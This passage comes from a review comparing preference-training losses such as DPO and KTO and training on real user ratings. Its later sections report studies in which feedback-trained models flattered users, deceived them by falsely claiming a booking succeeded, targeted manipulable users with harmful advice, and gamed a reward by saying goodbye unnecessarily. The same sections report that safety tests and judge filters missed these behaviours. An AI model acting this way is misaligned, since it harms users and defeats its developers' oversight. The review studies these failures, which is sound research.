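| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 611 | 12.1 / 12.6 | 14.4 / 15.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6,113 | 13.0 / 13.7 | 16.7 / 18.2 |

Training DPO on ten times as many pairs raised its corrected win rate by only about one point. On Llama, KTO with 611 pairs did better than DPO with 6,113. Lee and colleagues also trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on medical and business data. Including those runs, KTO had a higher raw win rate than DPO in all 12 comparisons and a higher corrected win rate in nine.

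Length may explain some of the raw lead. In one medical test with 10% of the data, KTO's raw win rate was more than twice DPO's (15.6% against 7.2%), but the length-corrected rates were almost equal. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, the two methods differed by at most 0.1 in these 12 comparisons. Lee and colleagues ran both as baselines for their own method, so the study wasn't designed to settle which is better.

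### Comparing answers or scoring them separately

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned their eight methods more thoroughly, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They trained every method on the same UltraFeedback pairs, starting from the same SFT model.

Four of the methods, DPO, SimPO, ORPO and IPO, use the difference between the two answers' scores, and IPO sets a target for that difference. The other four, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, push the preferred answer up and the other one down separately, although Cal-DPO also includes a comparison term. The test didn't include KTO or BCO, but two of the losses are close to them. APO-Zero is KTO with z0 fixed at zero and equal class weights, apart from a constant. ASFT uses binary cross-entropy, as BCO does, but without a reward shift, and its score is the log-odds of the answer instead of the implied reward.

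The table gives win rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a test of difficult user requests. The SFT model scored 2.6%.

| Compares the answers | Win rate | Scores answers separately | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.0 | APO-Zero | 17.3 |
| IPO | 19.1 | NCA | 15.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | Cal-DPO | 15.2 |
| ORPO | 20.9 | ASFT | 13.5 |

Every method that compares answers beat every method that scores them separately. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so if the grouping doesn't matter, a division this extreme has a probability of 0.014. The same separation appeared with Mistral-7B. The results were mixed with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On a summarization task with that model, APO-Zero had the highest win rate, at 92.6% against 91.2% for DPO.

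The evidence that DPO beats KTO is weaker than the evidence for a difference between the two groups. DPO leads APO-Zero by only 1.7 points on ArenaHard, and each score has a reported margin of error of almost 2 points. The learning rate search also stopped at 1e-6, below the rate that KTO's developers recommend. Still, this is the best evidence that comparing the two responses in the loss helps when pairs are available.

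Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to the average score that the model gives to answers to a prompt. DPO always pushes the two answers by equal amounts in opposite directions, which leaves the sum of their scores alone. Separate losses can push one answer harder than the other. For a preferred answer with a scaled reward of 3 and another with a reward of 1, the formulas give these pushes on the scores:

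| Loss | Preferred answer | Other answer | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| KTO with z0 = 0 | +0.05 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Cross-entropy | +0.05 | −0.73 | −0.68 |

The model already ranks this pair correctly, yet the separate losses mostly lower the prompt's average score. If the rewards were −1 and −3, the losses would raise it. In both cases they pull the average towards the shared baseline of zero, which does not improve the ranking. The prompt offset again causes this, even though every prompt has one good and one bad label. In a log with one rating per prompt, there would be no second answer to counter any of the push.

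According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, this adjustment uses some of the model's capacity to learn. They expect a difference only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has spare capacity on easy tasks and can't make the adjustment on very hard ones. Toy experiments and an analysis of real data support the idea. But it is hard to predict which tasks are intermediate for a given model, and Gorbatovski and colleagues leave open whether removing the differences between prompts might sometimes be useful.

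### One answer per prompt

Even when preference pairs are split into separate examples, KTO still trains on both answers to every prompt, so Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained it on one randomly chosen answer per prompt. On UltraFeedback this halved the data, and the GSM8K score fell from 53.5 to 50.0, still 10 points above DPO's. The average over six benchmarks barely changed, mainly because a gain of 6.5 points on TydiQA offset losses on other benchmarks.

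Many prompts in OpenAssistant have several answers, and keeping one per prompt removed 72% of the data. KTO's win rate was 0.631 on the reduced data and 0.652 with all answers, compared with 0.600 for DPO. This suggests that removing most of the answers had little effect on KTO's win rate. All three confidence intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that KTO with one answer per prompt beats DPO.

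A test that gave both methods the same number of answers would be more favorable to KTO, since it could train on one answer from each of twice as many prompts. No one appears to have run this test.

These experiments discard the second answer before training, but the label on the remaining answer still records how the two compared, so it contains a baseline for that prompt. In the egg and sourdough example, a comparison would label the careful answer good and the hasty one bad on both prompts, whereas users who rated answers singly approved of both egg answers and neither sourdough answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the OpenAssistant test resembles naturally unpaired data because people wrote each answer without reference to the others. However, the labels still came from comparing those answers.

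Program tests label each answer without comparing it to another. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* compares DPO and KTO trained on solutions from the same pool. DPO used pairs of one passing and one failing solution, while KTO used the individual pass or fail labels. KTO was ahead on five of the seven reported scores, which range from 0 to 1, and the two methods never differed by more than 0.012, so training on single labels caused no measurable loss here.

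Training on single labels can also use problems for which no pair can be made. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and writes eight solutions, all eight will fail 43% of the time, leaving DPO no passing solution to compare them with. KTO can use all eight, but their labels mostly reflect how hard the problem was, so the extra data is less useful than its quantity suggests.

### Turning pairs and scores into labels

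Splitting a preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable answer is crude because a comparison only ranks the answers. Suppose a rater scores two answers 2 and 3 out of 10. Splitting labels the second one desirable, and KTO then makes a poor answer more likely. If the scores are 8 and 9, splitting labels a very good answer undesirable. DPO only requires the better answer to become more likely relative to the other.

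If scores are available, a cut-off avoids these errors but ignores the difficulty of the prompt. A more useful question is whether the answer is better than what the model usually writes for that prompt. The three conversions can give three different results:

| Scores | Model's usual score | Splitting the pair | Cut-off at 5 | Compared with the usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 6 | bad, good | both bad | both bad |
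| 8 and 9 | 6 | bad, good | both good | both good |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | bad, good | both bad | both good |

In the last row, the prompt is so hard that both answers, even the one scoring 2, are better than the model's own. A cut-off at 5 would train the model against both.

Ethayarajh and colleagues expected KTO to improve with a better way of converting preference pairs into labels than splitting them, but left this to future work. Jung and colleagues set the cut-off for a good label at the top helpfulness score, and Richemond and colleagues set it at the batch average. Neither cut-off accounts for the difficulty of the prompt.

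Neither experiment compares a cut-off with splitting on the same data, so the benefit of better labels is unknown. The nearest evidence is the DRO ablation, where a baseline for each prompt moderately outperformed one for each batch. If several answers to each prompt have scores, subtracting the prompt's average score before labelling is an easy way to approximate the last column of the table. The approximation is good only if the model being trained, or one of similar quality, wrote the answers. If a much stronger model wrote them, the average is too strict a standard, and some answers worth learning from will be labelled bad.

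Another option is to keep only the pairs whose scores fall clearly on opposite sides of the cut-off, such as 3 and 8, so that splitting and thresholding give the same labels. The labels are cleaner, but there is less data, and each remaining prompt has one good and one bad answer.

### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, estimate that an expert comparison takes 5 to 10 minutes and costs 10 to 30 dollars. At those prices, the 611 pairs in their smaller experiment would cost about 6,000 to 18,000 dollars, and a dataset the size of the full UltraFeedback would cost 0.6 to 1.8 million dollars. UltraFeedback avoided this expense because its ratings are synthetic.

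They give no matching figure for a single rating. If judging one answer takes half as long as comparing two, the same budget buys n comparisons or 2n ratings. Splitting n pairs gives KTO 2n labels, the right number for such a test, but they aren't the labels raters would have given to single answers. The published experiments therefore don't show which format is better for a fixed budget.

More labels don't necessarily mean more information. A comparison with two equally likely outcomes provides at most one bit, and so does a rating if good and bad answers are equally common. But if users approve of 90% of answers, a rating provides at most 0.47 bits, so two ratings are worth slightly less than one balanced comparison. Some of the information in a rating also concerns the difficulty of the prompt rather than the quality of the answer.

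Choosing carefully which answers to compare can also make paired labeling more efficient. Generating extra answers is cheap and human judgments are expensive, so *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats this choice as an optimization problem. Eight answers to one prompt, for example, allow 28 comparisons. A fair test at equal budgets would have to let the paired method choose its comparisons well and the unpaired method choose which answers to rate.

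Unpaired training becomes more attractive when users rate answers while using a product, because each rating then costs the company almost nothing. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected the larger volume of such data to make up for its weaker signal, so they were surprised that KTO did so well when trained on the same data as paired methods.

### Mixing pairs and single answers

A developer can also use both formats. Semi-supervised preference optimization (SSPO), the method from Lee and colleagues, combines a few pairs with many answers that have no label at all. It uses the pairs to learn a reward, then labels each remaining answer according to whether its reward exceeds a threshold δ. The method chooses δ to minimize the estimated rate of wrong labels:

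error(δ) = P(good) · share of good answers below δ + P(bad) · share of bad answers above δ

If 20% of the preferred answers in the pairs fall below the threshold δ and 30% of the rejected ones lie above it, and both labels are equally common, the error is 25%. The method re-estimates δ as the rewards change. At first the loss uses only the pairs. Their weight then declines towards their share of the data, which is 2.9% for 611 pairs and 20,786 unpaired answers.

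Lee and colleagues prove that, under demanding conditions, a threshold separating all good answers from all bad ones exists with high probability. For a 90% guarantee with 611 pairs, the formula requires the average rewards of the two groups to be about 8.7 standard deviations apart. The minimum-error threshold is useful without such a clean separation, so support for the method depends on the experiments.

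With Mistral-7B, SSPO reached a corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 26.7% from 611 pairs and 30.0% from 6,113. DPO and KTO reached at most 18.8% with either amount. With Llama-3-8B and 611 pairs, SSPO scored 14.8%, compared with 14.4% for KTO and 14.9% for another semi-supervised method. With 6,113 pairs, it beat KTO by 4.0 points.

SSPO also used about 20,800 UltraChat answers that DPO and KTO didn't. The starting models had already trained on UltraChat, but a second round of imitation could still account for part of the gain. In one published example, KTO's model answered a question about sewing on a button in two vague sentences, while SSPO's model gave numbered steps in the style of a similar UltraChat answer. A control that adds SFT on the same texts to DPO or KTO would show how much the estimated labels contribute.

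In the toy experiments with ten pairs and half of the preferences reversed, SSPO ranked 75.7% of test pairs correctly, even though the labels contained no information about which answer was better. With 100 such pairs, its accuracy fell to 56.3%. The higher figure is hard to interpret because it must come from chance or from something other than the labels.

SSPO also uses one threshold for all prompts. Its reward is the average log-probability per token, without a reference model, so it is higher on prompts with predictable answers. A mediocre answer to such a prompt may pass the threshold while a good answer to an unusual prompt fails. Real ratings could replace the estimated labels, but they would have their own prompt offset.

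The gradual shift did only slightly better than a constant weight. With Mistral-7B and 6,113 pairs, it produced a win rate of 30.0%, against 29.3% when the pairs had a constant weight of one half. A fixed mixture is therefore a reasonable start for combining a paired loss on comparisons with an unpaired loss on ratings. Splitting the pairs and training on everything with KTO is simpler, but the loss then no longer uses the comparison within each pair.

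### Choosing a format

When reliable pairs exist, a paired loss is the better default for models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The evidence is moderately firm because it comes from a well-tuned comparison with two model families, but that comparison didn't test KTO. Where pairs are few, KTO is worth trying on the same data, given its results with 611 and 6,113 pairs. Each method needs its own learning-rate search, since a shared setting usually favours one of them.

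Label noise is a less certain reason to prefer KTO, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends it for noisy labels. No direct test has established the noise level at which KTO starts to outperform DPO, and noise-resistant paired losses are also available.

If the data consists of single ratings, DPO can use only prompts that have both a good and a bad answer, which can then form pairs. KTO and BCO are the natural choices for the rest because they don't need pairs, though there is much less evidence about how well they perform on labels given without any comparison. If all the answers are good, ordinary SFT is simpler and did about as well as KTO in the one small comparison.

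When labels come from a program or another automatic checker, the choice between single labels and pairs seems to matter little. The two formats performed almost equally in the coding experiment, and single labels avoid the work of building pairs. Pairs still have the advantage of giving passing and failing solutions equal weight on every problem, so a developer who trains on single labels should check that a few very easy or very hard problems don't dominate the labels.

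For a company that still has to collect its data, the choice between paired and unpaired labels depends largely on how much effort a second answer adds. When experts spend most of their time understanding the question, reading another answer adds little work, and the comparison provides a baseline for that prompt. But a second answer interrupts users who would otherwise just press a button after reading an answer they wanted anyway. Combining a small set of expert comparisons with a large set of user ratings is a sensible compromise, though the experiments that support it used estimated labels, not real ratings.

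## Training on ratings from real users

Most experiments on unpaired losses took their labels from paid raters, other models or automatic checkers. Product users, by contrast, decide whether to rate an answer and get no instructions on what makes an answer good.

### Which answers get ratings

Users rate very few answers. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant that Google's developers use at work. Over nine weeks, 372 fairly regular users had about 6,300 conversations with it and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%). On Meta's chatbot, about 0.1% of messages get a heart, called a Love reaction, according to Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give ratings such as thumbs-up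 or thumbs-down.

A large product still collects plenty of ratings at these rates, but they may not represent all its answers. Suppose users are satisfied with 8,000 of 10,000 answers, and rate 0.5% of the answers that satisfy them and 2% of the others. The log then holds 40 good labels and 40 bad ones, although 80% of the answers were satisfactory. In general,

odds of a good label = odds that the user is satisfied × (rating rate if satisfied / rating rate if dissatisfied)

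In the example, the last factor is a quarter. If it is the same for all answers, class weights can correct for it. If it varies by topic, it adds another prompt offset, which reweighting by prompt can reduce. If it depends on the answer itself, no baseline can remove it, because two answers to the same prompt have different factors.

In Meta's data, how often users leave a Love reaction varies with both the topic and the answer. Love reactions cluster in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and emotional bonding with the AI. Users often give them at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" are twice as likely to get one as the average message.

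### What a thumbs-up measures

Ratings do carry information about satisfaction. Han and colleagues compared new users' first-day ratings with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for how much they used the chatbot on the first day. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds of staying, and the same increase in the share of thumbs-down ratings was associated with 7% lower odds. These are correlations. People who already like a product may be more likely both to praise it and to return.

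User satisfaction is an imperfect guide to correctness. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one. Meta's reward model, trained to predict Love reactions, was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom react warmly to refusals.

The largest study of what users approve of is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which comes mainly from Anthropic. It classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The classification looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming a belief in a conspiracy against them, replace the user's moral judgments or take over personal decisions. Conversations with moderate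 or severe potential for any of these harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, and this held across subjects.

Ratings were also above average when the conversation showed that a user had adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had already acted against their own values or judgment, and these users often expressed regret. Users can only mark down harm they have noticed, and they may not have noticed it yet if they rate an answer straight away. Sharma and colleagues caution that each rating covers a whole conversation and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Users who give ratings are also self-selected.

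### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had finished releasing the update on 25 April and began rolling it back three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

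The update added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

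A modest new signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward favours a candid answer by 1 point and the user signal favours a flattering one by 3 points. If the user signal has 20% of the total weight, the candid answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. At 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI didn't publish the weights it used.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Its user trials also rely partly on thumbs ratings, so a preference for flattery could influence both the training and the trials.

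In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It later added that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when user trials look good. Neither post mentions KTO. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning in which several reward signals score newly written answers, so the episode is evidence about the ratings and how OpenAI combined them with other rewards, not about the KTO loss.

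### KTO with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used KTO with simulated users. Language models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, simulated the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.

In each training round, the current model talked to simulated users, and the program labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations desirable and the worst-rated sixteenth undesirable. The program then trained the model for one epoch with KTO at β = 0.1 and began the next round with the updated model. The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training.

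The four environments covered about 128,000 opening situations:

| Environment | Why the ratings mislead | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Users reward support for a harmful wish, such as to drink, steal or gamble | To encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Booking assistance | Users can't see that the booking tool has failed, and dislike hearing about errors | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
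| Advice on an action | Users who take a harmful step enjoy it at first and rate the conversation higher | To leave out the risks and nudge users towards the step |
| Political questions | Users reward agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considers selling medication from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained model calls the plan clever and tells her how to hide it. Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

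Users in therapy-style conversations are unlikely to all reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues mixed users who did with users who rewarded sound advice. Background notes in the prompt described the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the second as independent. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating the rest appropriately.

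KTO's majority rule doesn't help here, because the prompt shows which group the user belongs to and KTO can learn a different answer for each group. The labelling rule may also increase the minority's influence. The published algorithm ranks all conversations together and keeps the top 6.25% as good examples, so 2% of users could supply almost a third of those examples.

The model could also learn whom to target from notes that didn't mention gullibility. In tests with equal numbers of both groups, it learned to target users whose notes suggested that they liked red and to spare those who liked blue, even faster than it had learned from the original notes. In another test, the opening messages were identical, so the model could infer a user's group only from the later conversation. After training, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with manipulable users and 20% of those with the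 others.

### Attempts to prevent the manipulation

Williams and colleagues first tried continued safety training, adding examples from Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF to each round, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy-style conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. Many harmful models scored about the same as the original, and the model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. A developer who relied on the tests could therefore wrongly conclude that safety training had worked.

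The second approach used GPT-4o-mini to judge conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that added the rejected conversations to the undesirable examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking environment, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

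Filtering failed for different reasons in different environments. In the therapy-style and political conversations, the judge caught most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the other two environments, the judge missed many of the subtler nudges. This happened in the booking conversations even though its input included the tool's errors and it had instructions to treat hiding them as deception.

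Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason before replying, it almost never reconsidered its harmful advice and usually justified it as good for the user.

These experiments show that such behaviour can emerge, but not how often it would with real users. The booking tool always failed, and the simulated rewards deliberately favoured harmful actions. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic and argue that the results matter if even a small share of real users give such feedback.

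### Meta's Love reactions

Meta combined a reward based on user feedback with other rewards and tested the result on real users. Han and colleagues trained a reward model called P[Love] on a million messages, labelled 1 if the user had given a Love reaction and 0 otherwise. They raised the share of positive examples from the natural 0.1% to 10% and used binary cross-entropy. Messages without a Love reaction are only presumed to be negative, so the model predicts reactions rather than quality.

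Meta could use P[Love] to predict how users would react to a new model before releasing it. For ten versions of the chatbot that hadn't been trained on Love reactions, P[Love]'s average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in reactions during live tests.

For training, the researchers started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and combined P[Love] with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The weights on those two were 0.7 and 0.3 throughout. They then tested three versions on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each:

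| Weight on P[Love] | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 28% rise is about 19% to 37%, well above zero. For the smaller rise, it is about 1% to 19%. In absolute terms, the larger effect is 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies.

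The models' tone became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The version with the highest weight on P[Love] also exploited the reward by ending conversations unnecessarily. In one example, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on P[Love] asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

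Han and colleagues conclude that user reactions can improve a model if other rewards balance them, and they prefer the version with a weight of 0.1. The test clearly shows that training can increase the reactions it targets. It is weaker evidence that users got better answers, because the main measure of success was also the training target and the separate helpfulness score fell.

### Feedback in the next message

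Users also give feedback in their replies, for example by thanking the assistant or complaining that its code still fails. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of each message that followed an answer. They found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share with thumbs ratings. The classifier agreed with human labels in 75% of a checked sample. Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one.

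Results of training on such messages are mixed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports gains on MT-Bench but none on a harder benchmark. *DRIFT* (2025) takes answers that dissatisfied real users as its bad examples and has the current model write new answers as the good ones. This turns single complaints into pairs, although nobody has checked that the new answers are better. With data from real conversations, DRIFT outperformed two other iterative methods, SPIN and IterDPO, on WildBench and AlpacaEval 2. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human interaction, which separates messages that revise an earlier answer from those that start a new task. Only a minority of messages contain an explicit correction.

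More recent work suggests that users' complaints contain useful information that standard evaluations can miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. They used one set of answers with inserted errors and simulated complaints, and another from real conversations. The table shows how often a stronger model judged that the revision had fixed the problem.

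| Data | Reviser | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The results for inserted errors are more reliable, because the automatic verdicts on them agreed closely with human ones. Agreement was weak on real conversations (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The test also favours a reviser that has read the complaint, because a problem counts as fixed if the revision addresses that complaint.

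Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the real cases in which only the revision with the complaint fixed the problem, and asked a strong model which revision was better. It chose the corrected answer in 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's. Replacing user feedback with a model's judgment can therefore discard the information that the model lacks. But the study tested revision, not training, so it doesn't show that a good-or-bad label taken from the complaint would teach a model as much as the complaint's text.

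Many complaints also apply to only one person. An automatic filter judged that 47.9% of the negative comments would apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not shown the first recipe was bad. Such a comment could help personalize a model, but in general training it would wrongly count against a good answer.

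### Faults of the label and faults of the loss

Williams and colleagues' simulated ratings contained a prompt offset because the program ranked conversations that began from different situations. A paired loss would remove this offset, along with differences in temperament between users.

It would not remove a preference for flattery. Suppose users approve of a flattering answer 80% of the time and a candid one 60% of the time. If their choices between the two follow the Bradley-Terry model, with each answer's strength equal to its odds of approval, they prefer the flattering answer in 73% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, DPO's optimum multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the candid one by about 18,000. With class weights balanced for an average approval of 70%, KTO also makes the flattering answer more likely and the candid one less likely.

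The experiments also suggest that the problem comes from the labels. Williams and colleagues got similar results when they replaced KTO with ordinary SFT on the best-rated conversations, though training was slower and less reliable. A paired loss would probably not have helped in their booking environment, because a user who can't see that the booking failed would also prefer the false confirmation in a direct comparison.

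In Meta's experiment, the farewells scored well because users had given hearts to similar messages. The missing baseline can't explain them, because the training procedure generated four answers to each prompt and selected among them by score. Any offset due to the prompt was the same for all four answers, so it didn't affect the selection.

OpenAI's user trials included side-by-side comparisons as well as thumbs ratings, and users still seemed to like the flattering update. The company didn't report the comparisons separately, so this is only weak evidence that users' paired judgments have the same bias.

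Judgments made to a different standard may work better than raw user ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing by the model's scores barely changed the share of such replies, so the model didn't have the clear tilt found in the raw ratings, but it didn't correct the problem either.

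Other remedies change what training rewards instead of the form of the loss. Han and colleagues suggest counting Love reactions only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness, so that a warm farewell can't make up for an unhelpful reply. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction addresses harm that users notice only later. But Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model, partly because they may have little to do with any particular answer.
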